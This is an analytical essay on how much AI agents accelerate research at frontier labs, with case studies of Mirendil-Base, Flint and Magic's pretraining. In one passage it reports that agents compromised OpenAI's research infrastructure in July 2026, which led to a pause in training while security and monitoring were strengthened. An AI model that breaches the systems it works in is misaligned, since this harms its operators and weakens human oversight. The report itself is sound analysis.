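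Researchers still use these agents heavily. In mid-August the median researcher by use used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October this had risen to $2,400. A fourfold rise in about two months is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). "Researcher" here means everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

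In October, the agents' combined running time came to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to this total as one that solves the problem in the same time.

In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Staff surveys are a poor way to measure productivity, however. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in an Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

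### Who writes the code and who leads the work

At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). But the company estimates that Claude led only 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic defines leading a task as completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If the engineer had found the fault and told Claude which lines to change, Claude would still have written all the code, but it would not have led the task. The index weights each task by human working time, so a ten-hour job counts ten times as much as a one-hour job.

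Some of the ratings behind the 26% come from Claude itself. If Claude gives itself too much credit, the figure will be too high, and a newer model with different standards could change the trend even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor this and other measures.

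At Google, too, AI writes most of the new code, but people still guide much of the work. AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The share was 25% in October 2024. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, and agents handled the other 12% or so without such help, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

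Google DeepMind's 12% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they should not be used to rank the two labs. Google DeepMind counted code changes, many of which may be tiny, while Anthropic weighted all research and development by time. Anthropic's definition also allows supervision and some human contribution, so a task that Anthropic counts as led by Claude could fall within Google DeepMind's 88%.

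### Code, tasks and progress

A lab can write far more code without improving its models much faster. Suppose a typical experiment takes ten days, with four spent writing code, three waiting for chips and training, and three deciding what to try and interpreting the result. If agents make the coding eight times faster, it takes half a day instead of four, so the experiment takes six and a half days and research moves about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the experiment would still take six days.

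OpenAI's charts show that code per contributor rose about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off, according to Grendel1209 (2026) in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. Experiments still need chips to run, however quickly agents write the code. In September, OpenAI had reported record numbers of experiments per person, but it noted that its supply of compute had also grown and that compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

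Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that faster coding can raise total code output only so far if the other parts of the work are a strict bottleneck. In the ten-day example, a team that wrote the same amount of code for each experiment could produce at most 1.7 times as much code as before. But according to the same filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They must therefore be writing much more code for each idea, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Some of this extra code is useful, such as tests and tools, but much of it may be worth little. That is why Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guessed in 2025 that having AI write 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive.

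Completed tasks are a better measure than lines of code, since somebody wanted each task done, but they don't measure progress. The Princeton team's agent handled its engineering well but wrote two poor papers. A lab's agents could likewise finish every task in a project that wasn't worth doing.

Estimates also differ on how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. The essay attributes an estimate of about eight times to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and interprets Anthropic's own statement as implying about forty. Because these estimates differ by a factor of eight, a productivity figure is of little use for estimating progress without an assumption about how one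 translates into the other.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company's internal evidence, found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic had been a little more cautious in August, when it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

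The measured acceleration is fairly well established, but its cause is much less certain. METR had no comparison group of researchers working without AI, and Anthropic's published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused the change. The usual explanation for that jump is large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models show no such jump until late 2025, so their acceleration may be the result of adopting the same technique later.

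That account fits the public scores, and it is hard to rule out without the evidence that Anthropic withheld. Grendel1209 adds that OpenAI's agents are not far behind Anthropic's, so if agents alone had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's report should also show a large speed-up. The number of experiments stayed nearly level, which counts somewhat against a large speed-up, although better-chosen experiments could speed up progress without an increase in their number.

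Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up. Decrypt reported that the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed one Gemini 4 model's unusually good score to more compute and organisational investment. But a few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview covered by *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

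Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI assistance could be supplying the extra effort needed to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. Still, the index is better evidence than an executive's remark, and it shows that a lab can have AI write most of its code without any visible change in how fast its models improve.

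### The pretraining-loss record

The loss of the base model is a more direct measure of progress in pretraining. OpenAI published this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for models going back to GPT-3.5, which it released in 2022. METR analysed the data two days later.

The test text is a fixed portion of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. The published measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct token. It is like bits per byte but counted per token, and lower is again better. It involves no judge, prompt or pass mark, and a lab can't improve it by writing more code or assigning easier tasks.

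METR fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and grows by about 17% a year at the later one.

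Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, predict a slowdown instead, because each further multiplication of compute reduces loss by less. Something in OpenAI's pretraining clearly improved. But the steeper line covers less than ten months and runs through only a few recent models, so the next model can change its slope considerably.

The record also can't show whether agents were responsible. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If so, the company solved an old problem, applied a backlog of ideas that people had worked out, and then trained several larger models in quick succession. That would produce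 a sharp bend in the line at about the right date without any help from agents. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

Accounts from OpenAI researchers support a mixture of the two. The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. So agents may have contributed more to the later part of the fall than to the bend.

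Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it measures the pretrained model before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

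In 2026, by contrast, loss began falling much faster while two general indices of capability stayed on trend. In a short research note on 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the note. Loss depends on how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a test score also depends on whether the model makes good use of a long chain of reasoning. Until someone settles the matter, a sevenfold acceleration in the fall of loss should not be taken to mean that capabilities are improving seven times faster.

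### What people at the labs still do

Much of the remaining human work is what the labs would find hardest to hire for. By their own accounts, people still do the following:

- Set the research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a model, pause it or release it. High-level planning is a minimal part of what agents write at OpenAI.
- Supply many of the ideas, as with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's researchers still criticise the agents' research judgement and complain of "AI slop".
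- Step in when an agent goes wrong, particularly on the longer tasks.
- Review code at Google, and approve at least some repairs before they go into use at Anthropic.
- Work out which of the agents' findings are true. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers about AI in science generally, validation is the new bottleneck.

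People also decide when to stop training a model. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, while staff strengthened security and monitoring.

Most of this list is research judgement, though agents have begun to do some of that too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude was choosing steps within projects that people had already selected, which is easier than deciding what a lab should work on. Even so, one OpenAI researcher expressed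 "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

Researchers now get from agents some of the expert help they used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Questions in one of the main internal support channels also fell, with no sign that they had moved to another channel staffed by people. A small team usually has no such specialists to ask, so it may benefit more from this change than from any other.

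### Teams without the experts

OpenAI's 46% success rate is for tasks that its researchers chose, described and checked. These researchers know roughly what an agent can do, and they can divide a vague problem into pieces it can finish. A beginner might hand over the whole problem or ask for the wrong thing.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, supports this. In those sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, but success meant accomplishing what they had set out to do, and someone with less expertise may set out to do something easier.

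The larger problem is checking the agent's work. If an agent succeeds at 46 of 100 tasks, the worst case is that the other 54 results look finished but are wrong. An expert who catches nine in ten of those failures would accept about 51 results, of which about 5 are wrong. A beginner who catches half would accept 73, of which 27 are wrong, more than a third. In practice many failures are obvious because the program crashes or the agent gives up, but the misleading reruns in InnovationEval were not obvious.

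The labs' agents also work in unusually good conditions. Experts have built the training code, tests and monitoring, so an agent is more likely to detect when it has broken something. The labs can also use models they have not released. Model use at $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000 a year for each researcher, over 250 working days. A lab can supply its own model for less than the list price, while a ten-person start-up buying that much for each person would pay about $6 million a year.

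In some respects, though, the labs' figures could understate how useful agents would be to a small team. OpenAI's researchers attempt things that nobody has done before, often in private code that wasn't in any model's training data. A team that wants to match last year's models can use published methods and well-documented software, which are more common in that data. It can also skip some of the work that agents do worst. OpenAI needs its own serving code because it has to serve an enormous number of users cheaply, and agents succeed at such tasks 25% of the time. A small team can download a free package instead.

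Monitoring is harder to skip, and the 79% result there is encouraging for a team with nobody to watch a run overnight. But it may be a poor guide to the rare faults that do the most damage, such as the seed bug that never showed up in SmolLM3's loss curve.

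## Mirendil-Base: a large model pretrained by one researcher with agents

The large labs' figures come from experts working with big clusters and unreleased models. Mirendil, a San Francisco start-up, provides a case closer to what a small team might attempt. Its post "Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team" (Mirendil, October 2026) reports that one researcher working with agents pretrained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute. The company gives the size of the model, Mirendil-Base, only as a range of 100 to 500 billion parameters.

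People had trained language models alone before, but much smaller ones. Vergnes debugged a 3.8-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card before renting bigger chips. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes three months of daily work on a 340-million-parameter model of nineteenth-century English. The project cost about $80, and AI wrote part of the code. Mirendil-Base is at least 26 times as large as Vergnes's model. A model of that size has to be split across many chips, and SmolLM3's developers lost a trillion tokens of training because of a mistake in splitting their model across just two.

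### Who did what

Mirendil made the job harder than it had to be by starting from an empty code repository and barring the agents from using an existing pretraining framework, which would already handle splitting a model across a cluster. According to 字母榜, they had PyTorch and JAX, two general-purpose libraries for building neural networks, and used popular open-source projects as examples. The researcher and the agents created the rest themselves, including the cluster software, the architecture, the training algorithm and the data pipeline. Mirendil says a better architecture, careful tuning of the data mixture and faster kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chips) made training much more efficient.

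A small team that only wanted a good model would ignore the first rule and download a framework. Following the rule does show that agents can produce this kind of software, though "from scratch" means less for an agent than for a person, because the models behind the agents were probably trained on the public frameworks.

Mirendil used only public training data: code from GitHub, web pages and open datasets. It bought no data, did not distil from another model, and used no synthetic data (text written by a model for training). It still benefited from other developers' models, because public code now includes a great deal that AI wrote, and because the agents must have run on models pretrained by others, since Mirendil-Base was the company's first pretrained model.

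The researcher and the agents divided the work almost cleanly into research judgement and execution. The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust, and stepped in when necessary. The agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed the failures.

Mirendil says that agents wrote more than 99% of the code, but that figure is a poor measure of how much the researcher contributed. Deciding to abandon a run that looks healthy, for example, requires no code. The number of times a person had to intervene would be more informative. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) reports that a researcher intervened at about 30 points in a different project, in which agents spent a week translating a 1964 mathematical result into a form that a computer can check.

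### What the $10 million covers

The figure includes agent usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final training run, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). It is more useful than the price of the final run alone because a newcomer has to pay for the experiments too.

At Karpathy's price of $3 per GPU-hour, $10 million would buy about 3.3 million GPU-hours if all of it went on chips. That is roughly 17 times what SmolLM3's full training took, or about 1,300 chips running continuously for three and a half months. Another team might pay more for the same work, because Mirendil has a multi-year agreement to use Google's AI chips and Nvidia hardware, and long contracts usually cost less per hour than short rentals.

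The $10 million covers compute but not wages. OpenAI's British staff cost £2.3 million each on average in 2025. At that rate, one researcher costs about £670,000 for three and a half months, and a team of 40 costs about £27 million, well over twice the compute bill. If the industry's rule of thumb is right and a model of this size takes several dozen people, agents removed the largest expense. But Hugging Face thinks two or three experienced people can pretrain something like Llama 3. Going from three people to one saves about £1.3 million, which does not change who can afford the project.

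The account also leaves out colleagues' work. Mirendil built a platform, Lor, that can run hundreds of agents in parallel for days, and the company uses it every day. If the researcher used Lor or an early version of it, other people's engineering was an important input, because a good harness can matter more than the model inside it. Another team trying to repeat the work would then have to build a similar platform or get access to Lor.

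### The score on seven repositories

Mirendil tested the model by measuring how well it predicted the code in seven outside repositories. These appeared after its training, so it could not have memorised them. The score is in bits per byte, the measure used in Karpathy's autoresearch. *Parameter Golf* notes that a model that gave equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would score 8.

A ten-byte fragment of code might consist of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.25. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 0.014, 0.152 and 2 bits, which add up to about 2.17 bits, or 0.217 bits per byte. Nearly all of the total comes from the third token, which was hard to guess. Code contains many easy tokens, such as closing brackets and names that appeared a line earlier. This is one reason scores on code are much lower than the roughly 0.99 bits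 per byte of the tiny models in autoresearch, which predict ordinary text.

The same number gives the size of a compressed file. A compression program can use a model's predictions to assign short codes to expected tokens and long codes to surprising ones, and the result takes up almost exactly the number of bits in that total. With Mirendil-Base, a megabyte of code would compress to 222,000 bits, or about 28 kilobytes. The table uses the scores that EconoTimes reports.

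| Model | Stage of training | Bits per byte | Compressed size of one megabyte of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Post-trained | 0.193 | 24.1 kB |
| Mirendil-Base | Base model | 0.222 | 27.8 kB |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Post-trained | 0.242 | 30.3 kB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Base model | 0.243 | 30.4 kB |
| Nemotron-550B-Base (Nvidia) | Base model | 0.247 | 30.9 kB |

Mirendil-Base needs about 9% less space than DeepSeek's base model to encode the same text, and 15% more than Kimi K3. Over a 40-character line, the gap between Mirendil-Base and Kimi K3 adds up to about 1.2 bits, so Kimi K3 typically assigned the correct line more than twice the probability that Mirendil-Base did.

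Kimi K3's real lead is probably larger than this test shows. Mirendil itself pointed out that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are post-trained, and 字母榜 explains that base models usually do better on this kind of test. A base model learns to match the whole variety of existing code, while post-training shifts probability toward certain answers. If programmers write a certain step in two ways equally often, a base model that gives each a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit every time. A post-trained model that gives the first way 95% and the second 5% has a loss of 0.07 bits when the programmer uses the first and 4.3 bits when the programmer uses the second, or 2.2 bits on average. Its more consistent style may make it a better assistant even though it predicts other people's code less well.

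People outside Moonshot can't tell from these scores how large the effect is for Kimi K3. If post-training had worsened its score by 0.010, its base model would score 0.183, and Mirendil-Base would trail it by 4.9 kilobytes per megabyte instead of 3.6. The same correction for GLM-5.3 would halve Mirendil-Base's lead over it.

That leaves DeepSeek's and Nvidia's base models as the fair comparisons, and Mirendil-Base beat both. Luck on a single repository is unlikely to explain this. To get its whole lead over DeepSeek's model from one repository, Mirendil-Base would have had to win there by about 0.15 bits per byte, more than half of DeepSeek's average score.

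Mirendil-Base more plausibly had an advantage because it specializes in code, while DeepSeek's and Nvidia's models also have to cover history, medicine and other subjects. If its training data were more recent than theirs, the data would also have included newer versions of the libraries that new repositories use. Both advantages are legitimate for a coding model, but they make the result weaker evidence that one researcher's pretraining was as good as a large team's. The company also ran the test itself and had an interest in the outcome.

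The comparison excludes the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because it requires the probability a model assigns to each token of code it didn't write, which companies that offer their models only through an API generally don't provide. So even on a favourable reading, the results show only that Mirendil-Base is competitive with leading open-weight models at predicting code. Its distance from the frontier is unknown.

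### Predicting code and writing it

Average prediction error is an imperfect guide to whether a model's code repairs will work. A single wrong token, such as "less than" where "less than or equal to" was needed, can break a program but barely affect the average. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but very different abilities, which shows how much training after pretraining can add.

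Mirendil published the scores before Mirendil-Base had been through that later training. About a week afterwards, the company announced Fern 0.1, a post-trained version. *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026) reports that the post-training was brief. Fern can take in up to 10 million tokens at once, or about 23 megabytes of code (nearly half a million lines). Mirendil intends it for jobs such as finding the cause of a failed run in several days of logs, or checking a training dataset for duplicates and leaked test questions. SmolLM3's and Marin's developers had to take great care over these jobs.

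A model that accepts ten million tokens may not use them well, as MoveTheNeedle.news notes. For example, it might process a week of logs and miss the one relevant line. Mirendil says it has confirmed the basic ability with RULER, a standard test of how models handle long inputs, and that fuller results will follow.

Outsiders have had little chance to check. On 13 November, access to Fern was still "coming soon" and Lor was open only by invitation, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026). A useful independent test would be to give Fern and its competitors the same unfamiliar repositories and count how many faults each repairs. Even then, a poor result would not prove that the pretraining had failed, because the short post-training could be the cause.

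The claim about a single researcher also covers only the pretraining. In PostTrainBench, agents working alone on much smaller models fell far short of the developers' own post-training, so teams following Mirendil's example may find that stage harder to delegate than pretraining.

Mirendil was already training two larger models when it announced its result. Mirendil-Base-Large, with between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters, was about 80% through its run. Mirendil-Base-XL, with between 2 and 10 trillion parameters, was about 19% through, and its score had nearly caught up with Large's, according to 字母榜. The company has given no date for either.

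That progress is a good sign for the software, because faults like SmolLM3's data-loading problem tend to appear only when a run gets longer or bigger. It is weaker evidence of the models' final quality, because larger models learn more from each token and loss falls fastest early in a run, so a big model normally approaches a smaller one's score quickly. The $10 million doesn't cover either run. 字母榜 attributes the larger models to money as well as agents.

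### The researcher's experience and colleagues

One objection is that the researcher worked at a company with unusual expertise in this kind of project. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, spent five years at Google DeepMind and co-led the team behind Minerva, a language model for mathematics. Neyshabur then co-led a group at Anthropic that was trying to build an AI scientist. The other founder, Harsh Mehta, worked with Neyshabur at Google DeepMind, then started Anthropic's effort to automate AI research, including the first version of its internal platform. They left to found Mirendil in December 2025.

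Kleiner Perkins' *mirendil building the system that builds systems*, an admiring account by a Mirendil investor, describes two more members of the founding group. Shayan Salehian had worked on post-training, reasoning and agent infrastructure at xAI, and Tara Rezaei had been a student researcher at OpenAI. By October, Mirendil had about 20 researchers and engineers, all from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

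Even if the researcher was not one of the founders, they had colleagues who could help. For example, if an agent reported that a new way of mixing the data had failed, a colleague who had seen the same thing at a frontier lab might know that the learning rate was probably too high. Five minutes of such advice could save a week of work, but a count of who wrote the code would not include it. The researcher may not have needed much of this help, but someone working alone would not have had it.

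So Mirendil's result is good evidence that one expert with agents can do work that used to take a team, but poor evidence that a competent programmer who has never led a pretraining run could do it. It would be a much stronger test if such a programmer repeated the project with the same budget and no specialists to ask. For similar reasons, 字母榜 concludes that the project has hardly lowered the barrier for ordinary people.

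That conclusion may be right about ordinary people, but agents could still let many more groups build such a model. Suppose 200 people in a country could do what this researcher did, and each project used to need 20 of them. The country could staff ten projects at a time. If one expert is now enough, it could staff 200, provided each had $10 million for compute. That is twenty times as many projects, even if beginners can't do anything they couldn't do before.

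Agents also make it easier for an expert to leave a large lab and start again elsewhere. Neyshabur and Mehta had a large pretrained model ten months after leaving Anthropic. They also recruited a team, but if their account is accurate, the pretraining did not need one. This matters for safety because the number of potential developers then depends less on how many complete teams exist and more on how many experienced individuals can raise the money.

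### Compute, data and judgement

Mirendil argues that until recently, a competitive model required a team of experts that took years to assemble. Now that agents do most of the hands-on work, it says, the limits are compute, data and the judgement of the person directing the agents. 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, describes the hoped-for result, in which groups working on chips, robots or medicines could train base models on their own data without being experts in pretraining.

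Mirendil believes this idea but also has a commercial interest in it, because such groups are the intended customers for Lor. Investors evidently find the idea plausible, since the company raised $1 billion in November from a group that included Google. The amount also shows how much money Mirendil's own plans require.

The first two limits are real. Compute at this scale still costs millions of dollars, and public data suited Mirendil unusually well because so much code is public. A robotics group might have far less of the data it needs, and a hospital's records are private and hard to combine with anyone else's.

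Judgement was always part of the talent barrier, and it includes both assessing the finished model and deciding what to do during training. In an example from MoveTheNeedle.news, robotics engineers want a model that recognises when a machine is starting to drift out of alignment. They can judge whether the finished model is any good because they know what a useful warning looks like and can test it on the machine. But if the loss suddenly rises halfway through training, they may not know whether to wait, lower the learning rate or restart. Mirendil's researcher could make such training decisions, while the robotics engineers would need either an agent that can make them or someone to ask.

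People can often do a small job without an expert, because a failed run costs little and the test on the machine will expose the failure. In a $10 million project, one wrong decision can use up most of the budget before anyone has a finished model to test.

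## Flint, Magic and public training recipes

Mirendil gives agents much of the credit for its model, but small teams can now also copy better published methods, rent faster chips, and hire people who learned the work at a large lab. If those advantages explain most of the recent successes, agents have reduced the need for scarce experts less than the companies selling agents suggest.

### Flint and the Eureka Machine

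Recursive, a start-up led by former Salesforce head of research Richard Socher, released its first model, Flint, in October 2026. Flint is a free, open-weight coding model that runs on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months. The company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, helped with nearly every part.

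The Eureka Machine proposes an idea, writes the code, runs a test and uses the result to decide what to try next. Karpathy's autoresearch works similarly, but the Eureka Machine follows several lines of research at once and combines promising ideas. People supervise it, according to WATTBA's *Gratis programmeermodel voor de laptop is grotendeels door AI zelf ontwikkeld* (2026). The Eureka Machine had already set records on three public benchmarks, including nanochat and the nanoGPT speedrun, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026).

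One of its jobs was to find an architecture that would run fast on a laptop. Flint is a mixture-of-experts model: its layers contain many small networks (the experts), and only a few of them process each token. According to *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨, 2026), Flint has 256 experts, six of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. The laptop has to store all 40 billion parameters but reads only about 2.5 billion of them to produce a token, which saves time because reading parameters takes up much of the time needed for each token.

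The search began with a conventional layout of 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open-weight model that Du and colleagues trained to win Kaggle medals, is the same size. The Eureka Machine varied the number and width of the expert subnetworks and chose the layout with the best projected mix of speed and coding ability.

After training, the system compressed the model by storing most parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. This cut the size of the 40-billion-parameter model by 71%, from 80 gigabytes to about 23, which fits on a good laptop.

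The output layer turns the model's internal calculations into a probability for every possible token, and engineers usually leave it at higher precision. The Eureka Machine compressed that layer too, because it is a large share of what the chip reads for each token in a model with so few active parameters. Training the compressed model to imitate the original, on answers the compressed model had written, then recovered most of the lost accuracy. Recursive says this took nearly half as many training steps as its usual method, and that the result scores within 0.7 points of the original.

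The system also wrote kernels for Apple and Nvidia chips. On recent Apple chips, a single kernel handles all the computation for each token, so the chip doesn't have to start many small programs one after another. Nvidia, an investor in Recursive, found that the new code made Flint 55% faster on one of its desktop machines, according to the news report *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026).

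That 55% is the clearest measure of what the agents added, because only the code changed, not the model. Kernels also suit an automated loop unusually well, because software can time a new version and check that its output still matches the old one in seconds. The Eureka Machine's choices of data and training settings may have mattered more for Flint's coding ability, but there is no similar before-and-after figure for them.

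### How well Flint codes

Flint scored 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, a test of changes to real software projects. Recursive says Flint beats every other mixture-of-experts model with fewer than 50 billion parameters on that test and two other coding tests. WATTBA reports that, among the models compared, only Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B had a higher average across six tests, and that it is much slower because it uses all its parameters for every token.

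The claim that Flint leads its class is doubtful. Ornith (2026), another developer of open-weight models, released a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in August and reports that it beat Flint on two of the three coding tests. It scored 68.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the model completes tasks by typing commands, and 79.0 on SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes real software bugs. The two companies may have used different test conditions. Recursive, for example, counted a Terminal-Bench solution as a failure if the model had looked it up online.

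SvelteBench is an outside test in which models write components for Svelte, a tool for building web pages. The compressed Flint scored 92.2%, and compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 93.3%. Flint was probably one correct answer behind, since scores go up in steps of 1.1 points, which suggests 90 attempts per model. Flint produced 27.6 tokens a second, compared with 9.1 for Qwen and 3.6 for Gemma. These speeds support the claim that Flint is fast, but the test is too easy to be a good measure of quality, since 31 models have perfect scores and Claude Opus 5.5 also got 93.3%.

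Will Knight, a journalist at Wired, used Flint to build a few small programs on a Mac, including a to-do list, and found that it handled every request well. Recursive advises users to break large jobs into smaller steps and give explicit instructions, because Flint needs more guidance than the big commercial models.

So Flint is a good small model, some way from the frontier. It is also a poor test of what agents can do for an ordinary small team. Recursive's founders include former research leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The company raised $650 million, and in July it signed a $410 million agreement for cloud computing over several years. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a team with those people and that much compute, working without the Eureka Machine, would have built a good laptop model in four months or needed a year.

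### Magic's fiftyfold saving

Six weeks before Flint came out, the start-up Magic reported a larger gain and explained it differently. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a base model that predicted text and code as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base but used about one fiftieth of the training compute. The training run cost roughly $0.5 million. The model from a later run, which cost about $4 million, beat every open-weight base model that Magic tested.

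The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to calculate how to change the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, N normally counts only the active parameters. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, took about 2 × 10²³ operations to train. Magic estimates that its $0.5 million run used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

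If Magic is right, it matched one of the best open-weight base models with less compute than Hugging Face used to train a 3-billion-parameter model. The gap is remarkable, even though the comparison is a little unfair to Hugging Face, which trained a small model for a long time so that it would take little compute to run.

Magic trained models of four sizes with the same recipe, measured how well each predicted data not used in training, and fitted a curve to the results. The scores are in bits per byte, so lower is better.

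| Model | Training compute (operations) | Private code | Research papers | Solutions to maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, smallest run | around 10²¹ | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| Magic, second run | around 10²² | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| Magic, third run | around 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, largest run | around 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Base | just under 10²⁵ | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
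| DeepSeek's compute divided by what Magic needs for the same score | | 48 | 45 | 127 |

To get the figure for code, Magic took DeepSeek's score of 0.202, found the point on its own curve with that score, and divided DeepSeek's compute by the compute at that point. One of Magic's runs scored exactly 0.202, so this figure hardly depends on the shape of the curve. Magic also says that a model as good as its $4 million one would cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe. This claim is weaker because it requires a guess about how DeepSeek's recipe would do at a size DeepSeek has not published.

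The tests look careful. The code came from Magic's own files and private code it had bought from other start-ups. The team removed any document that shared a run of 96 characters with the training data, and another company, Fireworks, checked the scores of the competing models.

### What the figure mixes together

Compute ratios are very sensitive to small differences in score. Between Magic's second and third runs, about ten times as much compute lowered the score on code by 0.020. A model that started 0.010 ahead, or about 5%, for an unrelated reason would therefore appear to have used compute at least three times as efficiently.

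The choice of subjects in the training data could easily produce an advantage like that, as it may have done for Mirendil-Base. Magic wants a model for coding and AI research, and it gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sport. Its results on research papers suggest that this choice matters a good deal. Its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 120-fold on computer science papers, 48-fold on engineering, 29-fold on physics and 21-fold on mathematics. A better optimizer should help about equally with all four subjects, so much of the difference between 21 and 120 probably comes from the training data.

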